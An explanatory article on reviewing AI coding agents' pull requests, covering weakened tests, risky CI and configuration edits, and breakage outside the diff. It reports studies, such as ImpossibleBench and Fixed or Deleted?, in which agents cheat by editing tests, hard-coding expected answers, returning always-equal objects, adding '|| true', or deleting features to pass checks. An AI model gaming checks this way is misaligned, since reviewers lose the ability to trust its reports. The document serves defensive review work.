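Mutation testing is slow. With 500 faults and a two-minute test suite, it takes about 17 hours on one machine. Teams can save time by placing faults only in the lines that a pull request changes, but this misses a weakened test if the code it covers didn't change. Placing faults in the code that the edited tests run is better. Some faults don't change the program's behaviour, so no test can catch them. Teams can avoid deciding what score is good enough by comparing the results before and after the pull request.

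*SWE Atlas* (Raghavendra, Dan et al., 2026) used a crude version of this method on tests that agents wrote. It ran each agent's tests on the working program, then again after replacing the relevant code with a stub that does nothing. The tests had to pass the first time and fail the second.

One task involved a function that processes incoming email in a document-management program, and the stub returned 0. GPT-5.4 tested the function with messages the program had already handled. The test asserted that the function returned 0, made no calls and left two messages in the mailbox, all of which were also true of the stub. The reference solution used unread messages and checked that the function marked them as read, which the stub couldn't do.

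Raghavendra and colleagues examined the top models' failures on this check and repeatedly found extensive tests with weak assertions. The best agent completed 44% of the 90 test-writing tasks. Completing a task also required covering everything on an expert's checklist, so 44% isn't the share of tasks with adequate assertions. Scores rose with each Claude Opus release from 4.1 to 4.7, so newer models probably do better.

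### What agents do to tests in real projects

*Testing with Coding Agents* (Milanese, Salzano et al., 2026) provides the best comparison with human developers. It covers 114,134 merged pull requests from 391 Java repositories, and 18,375 of the pull requests showed signs of a coding agent's involvement. The study compares pull requests of similar size within the same repository. This matters because agents are more common in projects that test less, so pooling all projects hides the difference between agents and human developers.

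On average, agent-supported pull requests deleted tests less often than human-written ones. In a typical repository, 55.0% of the agent-supported pull requests changed test code, compared with 45.8% of the human-written ones. Per 100 pull requests, the agent-supported group had about 7 to 10 more that added a test, 5 to 8 fewer that modified one, and 1 to 4 fewer that deleted one. Among pull requests that changed only tests, 4.6% of the agent-supported ones deleted a test, compared with 8.1% of the human-written ones.

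Milanese and colleagues also looked for existing tests that lost every explicit check when modified. This happened to 0.79% of the modified tests in agent-supported pull requests and 0.49% in human-written ones. The researchers draw no conclusion about which group weakens tests more, because most cases came from a few projects and some edits may just have moved the checks into a helper function. The measure also misses edits like the one in the shop example, because "is not null" still counts as a check.

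Agents' reluctance to modify tests has a drawback, since tests also need updating when the program changes. Milanese and colleagues cite an experiment by Shang and colleagues in which three coding agents repaired failing tests. The agents did worst on tests that still passed but no longer checked the updated behaviour, because they relied on failures to guide their work.

*All Smoke, No Alarm* (Banik, Chowdhury and Shamim, 2026) reports a much more alarming figure. Of 86,156 test-file patches by five agents, 80.2% had no assertions or only weak ones, such as a check that a value isn't null. However, the study searched only the lines that each patch added, so a patch that edits one line of setup in a thorough test file counts as having no assertions. The study also had no human comparison group.

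Newly created files are better evidence, because the patch contains the whole file. The share of these files with strong assertions, such as a comparison with an expected value, ranged from 18% for OpenAI Codex to 67% for Claude Code. Even 67% is hard to reconcile with the Java study, where only 6.4% of the tests added by agents had no explicit check, compared with 10.6% of those added by humans. The gap is partly because the Java study also counted weak checks and looked at individual tests instead of files. The languages also differed, and the search patterns matched human labels in only 86.7% of a sample. These results seem to show that many agent-written tests check little, but not that four fifths of them do.

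Banik and colleagues also compared merge rates. Pull requests with only weak assertions merged more often (72.6%) than those with several kinds of strong assertion (59.7%), but the second group was larger and came from more popular projects. After adjusting for these and other differences, the odds of merging were 28% higher with strong assertions. Strong assertions may therefore make a merge slightly more likely.

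Dipongkor, Baral and colleagues (2026), in *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests*, studied 4,882 Java and Python pull requests by agents. Of those that changed the program's code, 49.6% also changed tests. Among the merged Python pull requests that changed both and whose coverage the researchers could measure, the agent's tests increased coverage of the new lines in only 22.5%. Most of the others added tests for other code.

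In one group of Java pull requests, agents deleted 82 tests and added 31, which appears to contradict the Java comparison. But the group contained at most 41 pull requests, all chosen because the agent's test changes had not improved coverage, so one would expect to find deletions among them. One or two large clean-ups could account for most of the 82.

### When a task can't be done honestly

In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) tested what agents do when the tests contradict the instructions. They altered the tests in existing coding benchmarks, for instance by changing one expected value from 2 to 3. They told the agents to follow the written task, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if a test was wrong. No solution that followed these instructions could pass, so every pass meant the agent had cheated.

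GPT-5 cheated on 76% of tasks from SWE-bench, which uses real multi-file projects, when a single expected value was wrong, and on 54% when two assertions contradicted each other. On short programming puzzles with one wrong value, it cheated on only 2.9%.

When Claude models cheated on the contradictory SWE-bench tasks, they mostly edited the tests. OpenAI's models used a wider range of tricks, such as recognising the test's input and returning the expected answer, or returning an object that compares as equal to everything. These tricks don't change the test file, so a reviewer who looks only for changes to tests won't find them.

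The models date from 2025, so the rates may not hold for current ones. *Truthgate* (2026) reuses the puzzle tasks to study what changes the rate of cheating and what detects it. *SpecBench* (2026) instead uses 30 long tasks, ranging from JSON parsers to operating system kernels, and compares an agent's pass rate on visible tests with its pass rate on hidden ones. A gap suggests that the agent wrote code for the tests rather than the task.

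An agent can cheat often on impossible tasks and still produce the modest averages seen in real projects. Suppose 1 in 100 ordinary tasks has a test the agent can't pass honestly, and it cheats on half of those. Only 1 in 200 of its pull requests would contain a cheat, too few to noticeably change an average. The Java study also includes only merged pull requests, so it leaves out any that a reviewer rejected for weakening a test.

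Agents in *ImpossibleBench* cheated somewhat more on the contradictory SWE-bench tasks when they could see which tests had failed and try again (38% on average, against 33%). In a pull request's history, an edit to a failing test that comes between several failed CI runs and a passing one therefore needs a closer look than a test change in the first commit.

### Removing the feature instead of the test

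An agent can also satisfy a check by removing the code that fails it. Wynter (2026), in *Fixed or Deleted?*, took 25 pull requests that each added a small feature and planted rule violations in them, such as a module that imported something the project's structure forbids. Three Claude models reviewed and repaired each pull request five times, first alone and then with findings from a commercial checker. The table gives the number of runs, out of 125, in which the agent got rid of the violation by removing the feature.

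| Model | Working alone | With the checker's findings | With findings and a deletion check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 (small) | 13 | 19 | 7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 (medium) | 31 | 29 | 2 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (large) | 44 | 17 | 0 |

Scored only on whether the violation was gone, the largest model would have received 80% when working alone, but it repaired the code and kept the feature in only 45% of runs. The deletion check, which reports when an agent removes a file that the pull request added, made a large difference. Wynter's company sells the checker, so independent replication would be useful, but the counts for agents working alone don't depend on the product's quality.

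The agents had no compiler and couldn't run tests, which may have made deletion more attractive. The deletion check missed 21 of the Python repairs, in which the agent left the file in place and deleted the new behaviour inside it.

This shortcut can be harder to see than a deleted test. If one commit on the branch adds a file and a later commit removes it, the file doesn't appear in the pull request's overall diff. To catch the removal, the reviewer has to notice that the description mentions a feature missing from the diff, or read the commits one at a time. The same is true of a test that an agent adds and then deletes.

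### Which checks help?

A check can't forbid all test deletions, because many are legitimate. When a project drops a feature, the feature's tests have to go too. Milanese and colleagues cite an older study of six Java programs, in which developers deleted newly failing tests more often than they repaired them, usually because the tested code no longer existed. The aim is to alert the reviewer to each removal so that somebody can ask why.

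The cheapest check compares the lists of tests before and after:

```sh
base=$(git merge-base origin/main origin/new-client)
git switch --detach "$base"
pytest --collect-only -q | grep :: > /tmp/before
git switch --detach origin/new-client
pytest --collect-only -q | grep :: > /tmp/after
diff /tmp/before /tmp/after
```

Comparing the list of test names before and after a change shows a renamed test as one removal and one addition. Skipped tests usually stay in the list, so CI should report them separately, which pytest does with the option `-rs`. The comparison doesn't reveal loosened assertions, because the test's name stays the same.

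A stronger check runs the old tests against the new code. With the proposed branch checked out, these commands restore the `tests` folder from before the pull request and run it:

```sh
git restore --source="$base" -- tests
pytest
```

In the shop example, this restores the exact assertion and produces the failure `assert 0 == 5`. The shop may have decided to offer free delivery above 5, so the failure doesn't prove there's a mistake. But the author should then state that change in the pull request, and the reviewer can compare the list of failures with the changes the author intended. Old tests may also fail just because the author renamed a function they call.

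Passing the old tests is almost no evidence that new code works if those tests don't run it. Dipongkor and colleagues measured how much changed code the old tests run by removing each pull request's test changes and running the remaining tests. These ran 61.5% of the changed lines in Java but only 27.0% in Python, and in 64.8% of the Python pull requests they ran none.

The checks cover different forms of weakening:

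| Form | Comparing test lists | Old tests on new code | Mutation testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleted test | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Skipped test | With a skip report | Yes | Yes |
| Loosened assertion | No | Yes | Yes |
| Stand-in for the tested part | No | Yes | Yes |
| New expected output | No | If the old output is restored too | Usually not |
| Fewer tests run | Yes | If the old settings are restored too | Yes |

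The middle column applies only if the new code is already wrong, because old tests can't fail on a fault that doesn't exist yet. Mutation testing can reveal lost protection even while the program still works, unless another test covers the same behaviour. It usually can't detect incorrect output that was accepted as the expected value, because a test that checks for the wrong value is just as strict as a correct test.

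A project can also require a particular person to approve changes to tests. GitHub lets maintainers assign owners to a folder, but the owner then has to approve every edit there, including new tests. Since agents add tests often, the approvals would soon become routine. A CI job that requires approval only when a test disappears or gains a skip marker would interrupt people much less.

Another option is to restrict what the agent can do. When Zhong and colleagues hid the tests, cheating fell almost to zero, but the agents also did worse on ordinary tasks. Making the tests read-only preserved the agents' honest performance and prevented test edits, but agents could still cheat in the program itself. Read-only tests suit a bug fix that already has a test, but not a change in requirements, where the old assertions ought to change.

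It may be more useful to let the agent stop and flag a faulty task for a human. When Zhong and colleagues gave agents this option, GPT-5's cheating rate on the contradictory SWE-bench tasks fell from 54% to 9%, though the effect on Claude Opus 4.1 was much smaller. Even so, the option is easy to add to an agent's instructions, and a message that a test seems wrong is far easier to review than a test that has silently stopped checking anything.

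## Why can a short configuration edit matter more than a long code change?

The number of changed lines is a poor guide to the risk of a configuration edit. An edit to the CI settings that disables a project's tests may be the smallest change in the pull request. If an agent adds 300 lines to a shop's parcel-tracking page, a mistake there mostly affects people who open that page. If it changes one number in a settings file, a mistake affects every program that reads the number, and the diff doesn't list those programs.

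Such edits are usually easy to read. Anyone can see that 30 became 3. To judge the change, a reviewer also needs to know which default the setting overrides, who reads it, and which environments use it. (An environment is a place where the program runs, such as a developer's computer, a staging copy for trials, or production, the copy that customers use.)

### Five kinds of configuration edit

GitHub's CI service takes its instructions from YAML files called workflows. Suppose somebody adds a filter to the one that runs the shop's tests:

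```diff
 on:
   pull_request:
+    paths:
+      - 'src/**'
```

The tests used to run on every pull request, but with the filter they run only when a pull request changes something in `src`. The delivery function is in `shop.py`, in the top folder, so a pull request that changes only that file can now break the function without triggering the tests. The reviewer has to know what the project keeps outside `src` to notice this.

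Build settings control how source code becomes the program that customers use. The shop might package itself with a Dockerfile, a recipe for a container that holds the program and everything it needs:

```diff
+ENV PYTHONOPTIMIZE=1
```

This edit makes Python skip every `assert` statement in the program, though it sounds like a way to make the shop faster. Python runs these statements by default. If the shop relies on `assert order.paid` before it dispatches goods, it will dispatch unpaid orders. Tests that run outside the container will still pass. The reviewer needs to know which environments use this container and whether any code depends on `assert`.

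An edit to access permissions can be just as short. In this one, the shop changes who may read the receipts it keeps in Amazon's storage service:

```diff
-  "Principal": {"AWS": "arn:aws:iam::111122223333:role/shop"},
+  "Principal": "*",
```

The asterisk means anyone, but a separate account-wide setting may block public access to the receipts. The diff shows neither that setting nor the contents of the storage folder.

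Runtime settings take effect while the program runs:

```diff
-payment_timeout: 30
+payment_timeout: 3
-new_checkout: false
+new_checkout: true
```

The first edit makes the shop give up on a payment after 3 seconds, assuming the unit is seconds. If the payment company sometimes takes 5, the shop may report a failure to customers whose cards the company has charged. The reviewer needs to know how long payments normally take and whether production uses this file. The second edit switches on a feature flag, a setting that lets a team merge code and activate it later. The flag may activate 2,000 lines that somebody reviewed a month ago, when no customer could reach them.

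Deleting a setting can be harder to judge than changing it. If somebody removes a `payment_timeout` line, the program falls back on a default that may be defined in another file or in a library. Python's `requests` library, for instance, has no time limit unless the programmer sets one.

Lastly, many projects have a file such as `AGENTS.md` that gives coding agents standing instructions:

```diff
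-Run all the tests before opening a pull request.
+Run only the tests for the files you changed.
```

No program behaves differently after this edit, so no test can fail. But agents that read the file may now submit changes that break other parts of the shop. The reviewer needs to know which agents use the file and whether a developer's personal settings or a second file in a subfolder override it. (Automated reviewers may read these files too, which raises problems of its own.)

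### A permissions change at Cloudflare

Cloudflare carries traffic for a large share of the world's websites. On 18 November 2025, many of those sites returned error pages for about three hours. The company's chief executive, Matthew Prince, published an account the same day, titled *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025*.

Engineers had changed the permissions on a database so that its users could see details of more tables. An existing program queried that database for a list of columns without specifying a set of tables. After the change, the results included duplicates. The program wrote the results into a file that Cloudflare's servers use to recognise bots, and the file more than doubled in size. The software that read the file crashed when the number of entries exceeded its limit of 200.

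The permissions worked as the engineers intended. Even a careful reviewer couldn't have seen the query or the 200-entry limit in that change's diff, because nobody had edited either.

### A workflow that checks its own edit

An edit to a CI workflow has an extra complication, which is that the edited workflow may be the one that checks the pull request. Suppose the shop's workflow has a job called `tests`, and an agent changes the command it runs:

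```diff
-      - run: pytest
+      - run: pytest || true
```

In a shell, `|| true` means "if that fails, report success anyway". If the same pull request also breaks the delivery function, this happens:

1. GitHub makes a trial merge of the agent's branch and the main branch.
2. It takes the workflow file from the trial merge, which contains the agent's edit.
3. The job runs pytest, and `test_small_order` fails.
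4. `|| true` turns the failure into a success, so GitHub displays a green tick beside `tests`.
5. The project's rules require a check called `tests` to pass. It has passed, so GitHub allows the merge.

The tick has the same name and colour as last week's, but it now shows only that the job ran to the end. After the merge, later pull requests will get the same tick even if their tests fail. Anyone who opens the log can still find the line `1 failed, 1 passed`.

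Soualhi and Suleiman call this a circular verification failure. Security specialists call the deliberate version Poisoned Pipeline Execution. An agent can add `|| true` without intending any harm, because it is a common way to get past a test that fails at random.

An author can also weaken a check without editing anything under `.github/workflows`. A workflow often runs only `make test` or `npm test`, and the command itself is defined in a `Makefile` or `package.json`, which also comes from the pull request.

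A reviewer can get round the problem by looking up what the check did before. This command prints the workflow from the main branch:

```sh
git show origin/main:.github/workflows/tests.yml
```

A reviewer can run those commands by hand on the proposed branch, using the old `Makefile` if it has changed, so that the pull request's edits can't make the checks more lenient.

### Which version of a workflow does GitHub run?

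The circular case depends on GitHub using the proposed version of the workflow, which it does for some triggers and not for others. According to GitHub's *Triggering a workflow*, GitHub looks for workflow files in the commit or branch that belongs to the event. GitHub's *Events that trigger workflows* lists that commit for each event. The main ones are:

| Trigger | When it fires | Version of the workflow |
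|---|---|---|
| `pull_request` | Someone opens or updates a pull request | Trial merge of the proposed and target branches |
| `pull_request_review` | Someone submits a review | The same trial merge |
| `pull_request_target` | Someone opens or updates a pull request | Default branch |
| `push` | Someone pushes commits | The pushed commit |
| `merge_group` | A pull request joins the merge queue | The queued merge |
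| `issue_comment`, `schedule`, `workflow_run` | A comment, a set time, another workflow | Default branch |
| `workflow_dispatch` | Someone starts it by hand | The branch or tag they choose |
| `release` | Someone publishes a release | The tagged commit |

An edited workflow can run as soon as its author pushes it to any branch, before anybody has reviewed it (see the `push` row). If the edit sends the project's secrets, such as passwords, to a stranger, rejecting the pull request afterwards won't get them back. For pull requests from a fork (an outsider's own copy of the project), GitHub withholds those secrets and gives the workflow a read-only access token. These restrictions don't apply to a coding agent that can push directly to the project.

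With `pull_request_target`, a pull request's author can't edit the version of the workflow that runs. But the trigger was designed for chores such as labelling pull requests from outsiders, and it gives the workflow access to the project's secrets and, normally, a token that can change the project. GitHub's *Securely using pull_request_target* describes a mistake in which developers tell the workflow to fetch an outsider's code and run `make test`. The outsider's `Makefile` then runs with access to the secrets.

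So this edit deserves more attention than most 500-line patches:

```diff
 on:
-  pull_request:
+  pull_request_target:
```

Changing a workflow's trigger from `pull_request` to `pull_request_target` also stops the workflow from running on the pull request that makes the change. The proposed version no longer responds to `pull_request`, and the version on the default branch doesn't yet respond to `pull_request_target`, so GitHub runs neither. Unless the project requires the check, the reviewer has to notice that it is missing.

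GitHub has tightened these rules. Before 8 December 2025, a pull request aimed at an old branch could trigger that branch's version of a `pull_request_target` workflow. GitHub's *Actions pull_request_target and environment branch protections changes* (2025) explains that attackers had used this to exploit flaws that maintainers had already fixed on the default branch. From 2 December 2026, GitHub also plans to block the trigger in public repositories that use its default policy. Its standard step for fetching code now refuses to fetch a fork's pull request in these workflows unless the workflow sets `allow-unsafe-pr-checkout: true`. GitHub chose that name so that reviewers would notice it, and other designers of settings could do the same. The refusal doesn't cover code that a workflow fetches by other means, such as a plain `git fetch`.

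### How often do agents edit CI files?

AI agents don't often edit configuration files. *When AI Agents Touch CI/CD Configurations* (Ghaleb, 2026) studied 8,031 pull requests from the AIDev dataset in which any of five agents had changed a YAML file. YAML files made up 3.25% of all the files the agents changed. The paper's summary describes this as the share of CI files, but only about a third of the YAML changes involved CI, or 1.1% of all the files changed. Of those, 96.77% were GitHub workflows.

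Counted by pull request, CI edits are less rare. Of the 33,580 in Ghaleb's comparison of merge rates, 2,383 changed CI settings, or about 7%. Maintainers merged 67.77% of these and 71.80% of the rest. The small gap conceals larger ones that point in opposite directions:

| Agent | Merged, with CI changes | Merged, without |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 77.01% | 82.89% |
| Devin | 63.37% | 52.52% |
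| Claude Code | 61.02% | 58.90% |
| Cursor | 60.00% | 65.74% |
| Copilot | 58.67% | 40.92% |

Ghaleb also collected the results of 99,930 workflow runs. Runs succeeded 75.59% of the time for pull requests that changed GitHub workflows and 74.87% for the others, a difference small enough to be due to chance. He concludes that agents' CI changes are as reliable as their ordinary code and that most may not need extra scrutiny.

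A successful run is weak evidence that a CI edit is right. Changing `pytest` to `pytest || true` raises the success rate by letting the step pass even when tests fail, and deleting a job that keeps failing raises it too. Copilot's runs succeeded more often when it had edited a workflow (74.75%, against 68.77%). Ghaleb suggests that such edits may be simpler or that the agents test them more thoroughly, but the figures would look the same if some of the edits had made the checks easier to pass. A run also tests only the jobs that the pull request triggers, so if an agent breaks the job that publishes a release, nobody finds out until the next release. Nor does a successful run show that a workflow has far more access than it needs, because the extra access doesn't make it fail.

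The study didn't compare what each workflow checked before and after, so it can't show whether the edits were right.

### Does anybody review these changes?

In a study of code reviews, Soualhi and Suleiman examined 26,999 merged pull requests, 2,574 of them by people and the rest by agents. They picked out those that changed both application code and infrastructure, which includes CI files, container recipes, automation scripts and the templates that set up servers. About 4.5% of the agents' pull requests changed both, compared with 3.3% of the human ones. Most of the agents' combined changes involved CI.

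Combined changes tend to be larger, which could by itself affect how people review them. Soualhi and Suleiman therefore paired them with pull requests that changed only application code. The two pull requests in each pair came from the same agent, used the same family of languages, touched the same kind of folder and changed a similar number of application files. Either both changed tests or neither did. Soualhi and Suleiman excluded the roughly 30% of combined pull requests that had no suitable match. The table gives the share of pull requests that merged without a review or comment from anyone but the author.

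| | Pairs | Application code only | With infrastructure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents, AIDev | 687 | 47.2% | 43.1% |
| Agents, MOSAIC-3M | 80 | 42.5% | 56.2% |
| People, MOSAIC-3M | 79 | 21.5% | 19.0% |

The paper's headline finding is that 43.1% to 56.2% of agents' combined changes merged without inspection in its two samples, but the infrastructure doesn't seem to be the reason. In the larger sample, adding infrastructure made an unreviewed merge slightly less likely. Unreviewed merges were more likely with infrastructure in the smaller sample, but that result is based on 80 pairs and could be chance. The difference between agents and people is much bigger, and it also appears among contributors with no formal role in the project, where 82.7% of people's pull requests received a review but only 63.6% of agents' did. After adjustment for size, tests and the project's popularity, the odds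 of a review were 63.7% lower for agents.

Someone may have read a change that was merged without a recorded review. A maintainer who asks an agent for a change may watch it work, read the diff and click "merge" without leaving a comment. If the agent's account has no formal role in the project, the change would count as an outsider's contribution even though a maintainer requested it. The combined changes without a recorded review merged in a median of 26 minutes in AIDev and 31 in MOSAIC-3M, which is long enough to read a small patch but probably not to work out what a new workflow does on release day.

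Reviewed changes took far longer, with a median of 50 hours in AIDev and 16 in MOSAIC-3M. In the matched AIDev sample, adding infrastructure raised the median time to merge from 3.47 hours to 16.60. The delay was greatest for CI files and server templates. But the typical difference within a pair was only 0.84 hours, so a minority of very slow merges probably accounts for much of the gap. MOSAIC-3M showed no clear delay.

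The pull requests all date from June and July 2025, so they are weak evidence of how current agents and their users behave. The study covers only popular open-source projects and merged pull requests, and AIDev lacks most of Claude Code's files. Companies with staff who maintain their servers may review infrastructure more strictly. Even so, a missing review record is a good reason to require one for the most important files.

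### Requiring particular reviewers

A `CODEOWNERS` file assigns people to paths. The shop's might look like this:

```
/.github/      @shop/build-team
/Dockerfile    @shop/build-team
/config/       @shop/operations
/AGENTS.md     @shop/maintainers
```

GitHub then asks the owners to review any pull request that changes their files. This request doesn't block a merge, but GitHub's *Available rules for rulesets* describes a setting that requires an owner's approval. Soualhi and Suleiman recommend using this setting for infrastructure folders and turning off automatic merging there.

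GitHub uses the `CODEOWNERS` file from the target branch, so a pull request can't remove its own required reviewer, but it can remove that reviewer for later pull requests. If several lines match a file, the last one applies, so adding `*.yml @shop/docs-team` at the bottom would make the documentation team the owner of the workflow files. Because `CODEOWNERS` is inside `.github` here, the build team has to approve such an edit.

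Requiring an owner's approval suits configuration better than tests, because agents edit CI files rarely enough that approvals shouldn't become routine. Choosing which paths need approval is harder, because a test command in `package.json` matters as much as the workflow that calls it, but developers edit `package.json` for many ordinary reasons. Owners also see the same diff as everyone else, so the rule works only if they already know what reads the setting. Neither study measured whether owners catch more mistakes.

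### Approving workflow files separately

A stricter policy is to keep workflow edits out of ordinary pull requests. The agent submits its feature in one pull request, which the existing workflow checks, and proposes the workflow change in another. A reviewer can then trust the passing check on the first and read the second without distraction. This causes some delay when a feature needs a new CI step.

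GitHub's *About rulesets* describes rules for private and internal repositories that reject any push containing changes to chosen paths. A team could block changes to `.github/workflows` by everyone except a few maintainers, which would also stop an edited workflow from running before review.

GitHub lets Enterprise Cloud customers require a workflow from a fixed branch, tag or commit to pass before a merge. Editing the project's own copy of the workflow then has no effect on the required check. The tests and the `Makefile` still come from the pull request, so edits to them can still change what the check runs.

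GitHub's *Workflow execution protections* (2026) describes a newer option, launched in June. Administrators list who may start workflows and which triggers they may use, and GitHub checks the list before each run. By default, anyone who can push to a repository can start its workflows. With the new rules, a team can let an agent push code without letting it start workflows. A trial mode reports what a rule would block, and it is worth using first because an overly strict rule could stop everyone's tests. The rules don't examine what a workflow does, so if a permitted person submits `pytest || true`, it runs as usual.

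### Comparing the settings that actually apply

None of these approvals tells the reviewer what a setting will do. For that, the most useful addition to a diff is the effective configuration, meaning the values each environment ends up with once the program has combined its defaults, settings files and environment variables. CI can work these out for the old and new versions and post the differences. For the shop's payment timeout, the result might be:

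| Environment | Before | After | Where the new value comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers' computers | 30 | 3 | Settings file |
| Staging | 30 | 3 | Settings file |
| Production | 60 | 60 | Environment variable |

Production has its own value, so the edit won't shorten customers' waits, as the diff seemed to suggest. It will instead make the staging copy behave less like production than before. A reviewer could hardly have guessed either from the changed line.

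Some tools can already show the settings or changes that result from a configuration edit. `docker compose config` prints a container setup with its files merged and its variables filled in. `terraform plan` lists the servers and other infrastructure that Terraform would create, change or destroy. For a custom settings system, a short script that loads and prints the settings is usually enough. The script has to leave out passwords, and CI should run the main branch's copy so that the pull request can't alter the comparison.

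The comparison won't show whether 3 seconds is too short, because that depends on how quickly the payment company responds. It also misses settings that a team keeps outside Git. Many companies change feature flags on a separate website, where one click can activate thousands of lines of code without a pull request. The only record of the change is in that website's log.

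## How can a change break code that the diff never displays?

An edit inside an ordinary function can also affect code that nobody edited, just as the new free-delivery threshold affected `report.py`, even though a function edit looks more self-contained than a change to a setting.

### A caller three files away

The online shop sends each customer a weekly email with the number of parcels on the way. A coding agent tidies up the function that looks up the parcels:

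```diff
@@ -4,5 +4,5 @@ import database
 def open_parcels(customer):
     parcels = database.find(customer.id, delivered=False)
     if not parcels:
-        return []
+        return None
     return parcels
```

A function that used to return an empty list for a customer with no parcels now returns `None`. The reviewer sees the whole function, with three unchanged lines above the edit and one below, and nothing looks wrong. Expanding the rest of the file reveals only an import and two blank lines. Even a longer file wouldn't show which other files import it, because a Python file lists only its own imports.

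The affected code is in three files that nobody edited:

```python
# account.py
def account_data(customer):
    return {"email": customer.email, "parcels": open_parcels(customer)}

# digest.py
def digest_data(customers):
    return [account_data(c) for c in customers]

# weekly_email.py
for entry in digest_data(all_customers()):
    count = len(entry["parcels"])
    send(entry["email"], f"{count} parcels on the way")
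```

For a customer with nothing on the way, this happens:

1. `open_parcels` returns `None`.
2. `account_data` stores the `None` next to the customer's email address.
3. `digest_data` adds the pair to a list with everyone else's.
4. `weekly_email.py` asks for the length of `None`, and Python stops with `TypeError: object of type 'NoneType' has no len()`.

No one further down the list gets an email. The error report names `weekly_email.py` but not `parcels.py`, because `open_parcels` had finished before the error occurred.

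A reviewer who tries out the website may find nothing wrong. If the account page only checks `if data["parcels"]`, it works as before, since Python treats `None` and an empty list the same way there. Searching the proposed version for the function's name is more useful:

```sh
git grep -n open_parcels origin/new-client
```

This finds `account.py`, but not `digest.py` or `weekly_email.py`, which never use the name. The reviewer would have to search again for `account_data`, and then for `digest_data`.

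A type annotation could have exposed the problem in the diff. If the function's first line had ended in `-> list:`, a type checker, which looks for values of the wrong type without running the program, would have flagged `return None`. The agent could have satisfied the checker by changing the annotation to `list | None`, but the diff would then have shown that callers must handle `None`.

### Five other routes

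An edit to a default argument affects only the calls that leave the argument out. Suppose the shop makes this change:

```diff
-def find_orders(customer, include_cancelled=False):
+def find_orders(customer, include_cancelled=True):
```

The monthly sales report calls `find_orders(customer)`, so its totals now include cancelled orders. Nothing crashes, and the error may go unnoticed for months.

A change can break code outside the diff through shared state, which is data that several parts of a program can read and change. Suppose a function receives a customer's basket as `items`, and somebody replaces `items = sorted(items)` with `items.sort()`. The function still produces the same sorted list, but the old version sorted a copy, while the new one reorders the basket itself. Another function that assumes the last item in the basket is the newest will now pick the wrong product, even though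 neither function calls the other.

Inheritance lets a programmer define a class (a template for objects) as a variation on an existing one. The new class, called a subclass, keeps the old one's methods except for those it overrides with its own versions. *DeltaImpactFinder* (2015) describes a class with a method `log`, which records one message, and a method `logAll`, which records several by calling `log` for each. Suppose a subclass overrides `log` to add the time to every message. If somebody then edits `logAll` to store the messages directly, the original class works as before, but messages recorded through the subclass's `logAll` no longer include the time. The subclass may be in another file or another company's project.

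Some code puts together the name of a function while it runs:

```python
pay = getattr(payments, "pay_by_" + method)
```

When a customer chooses "card", this line looks up `pay_by_card`. The full name doesn't appear in the line, so a search for it may find only the definition. An agent might reasonably conclude that nothing calls the function and delete it, which would break card payments.

Programs can also depend on each other through data. Suppose the shop writes a daily file of orders for the warehouse's program, and an edit changes the date format from `2026-03-04` to `04/03/2026`. If the warehouse program parses dates as month first, it reads 4 March as 3 April. It will probably reject any date after the 12th of a month, so the problem may not surface for over a week. The warehouse's code may be in a different repository that the shop's reviewers can't search. A single program can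 have the same problem when a new version has to read files that an old version saved.

Tools can easily recognise some of these edits. *Safer Builders, Risky Maintainers* (Ferdous, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) searched Python pull requests for changes that could break other code, such as removed functions and altered parameters or return types. It found such changes in 3.45% of agents' patches and 7.40% of people's, counting the changes to one file in one commit as a patch.

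For routine maintenance, agents had higher rates than people, at 6.72% versus 4.36% for refactoring and 9.35% versus 4.95% for chores. Refactoring is supposed to leave behaviour unchanged, so reviewers may not look for broken callers. But the tool checked only the syntax of the changed code and couldn't detect whether anything depended on it. It would probably have missed the edit to `open_parcels`, which has no annotation and keeps its name and parameters.

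### Two correct changes that fail together

Two changes that are each correct can break a program when combined. *Detecting Semantic Conflicts with Unit Tests* (2023) describes a case based on a merge in jsoup, a Java library for web pages. A method made two calls to `normalizeWhitespace()` when one was enough. Two developers noticed and each removed a different call, so the merged method had neither.

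| Version | First call | Second call | Whitespace normalised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | Present | Present | Yes |
| One developer's branch | Removed | Present | Yes |
| The other's branch | Present | Removed | Yes |
| After both merge | Removed | Removed | No |

Git reports no conflict because unchanged lines separate the two edits. Each reviewer sees one removed line and is right that the call was redundant.

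The same thing can happen with `open_parcels`. One agent could change the return value and correct every existing caller, while another adds a new page that calls `len(open_parcels(customer))`. Both pull requests pass their tests. If the second check ran before the first pull request merged, it tested the new page against the old return value. A merge queue prevents this by testing each pull request together with those ahead of it, provided that some test covers the new page.

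It is unclear how often this happens. In *Passes Alone, Fails Together*, Xia, Wu and Park (2026) ran the same tests on pairs of patches separately and combined, and counted only the failures that the combination introduced. They found one such failure in 834 runs on 417 pairs of merged pull requests from Django, a Python web framework. On tasks they built around 12 real Django functions, agents' changes interfered in 97% of runs.

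The low figure is probably closer to what a maintainer of a well-reviewed project would see. But developers may have fixed any conflicts in those pull requests before merging them, and the result is weak evidence of what would happen on a team running ten agents on the same module at once. Xia and colleagues warn that the high figure doesn't estimate real-world frequency either.

In a multi-agent experiment in *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (2026), one agent called another's module with an argument that the module didn't accept, and 34 tests failed until a third agent fixed the module. In another experiment, in *CooperBench* (2026), one agent added two functions to a file while another rewrote a class there. The merge produced no conflicts, but the merged file lacked the two functions, so the program couldn't import them.

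Telling an agent about the other change helps if the message has enough detail. In Xia and colleagues' constructed tasks, a message describing the finished change recovered 82% of runs. In an example from *The Specification Gap* (2026), two agents wrote parts of the same class, one storing its data as lists and the other as dictionaries. A merging agent that received the original specification passed 30 of 31 tests. With a correct list of the conflicts but no specification, it passed 2. The likely reason is that the agent couldn't tell from the list which version was intended, though this is only one example.

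### How well do AI reviewers find bugs outside the diff?

Human reviewers seldom mention code beyond the change. In *Reviewing Beyond the Change*, 6.5% of 92,042 comments on agents' pull requests named an existing item outside the change. The true share is probably higher, because the method misses many references. It also doesn't count reviewers who checked a caller, found no problem and wrote nothing.

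*(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) tests AI reviewers more directly with CRBugBench, which is built from bugs that people had confirmed. It has 1,000 review tasks from 98 open-source repositories and 800 from two very large private repositories at one company.

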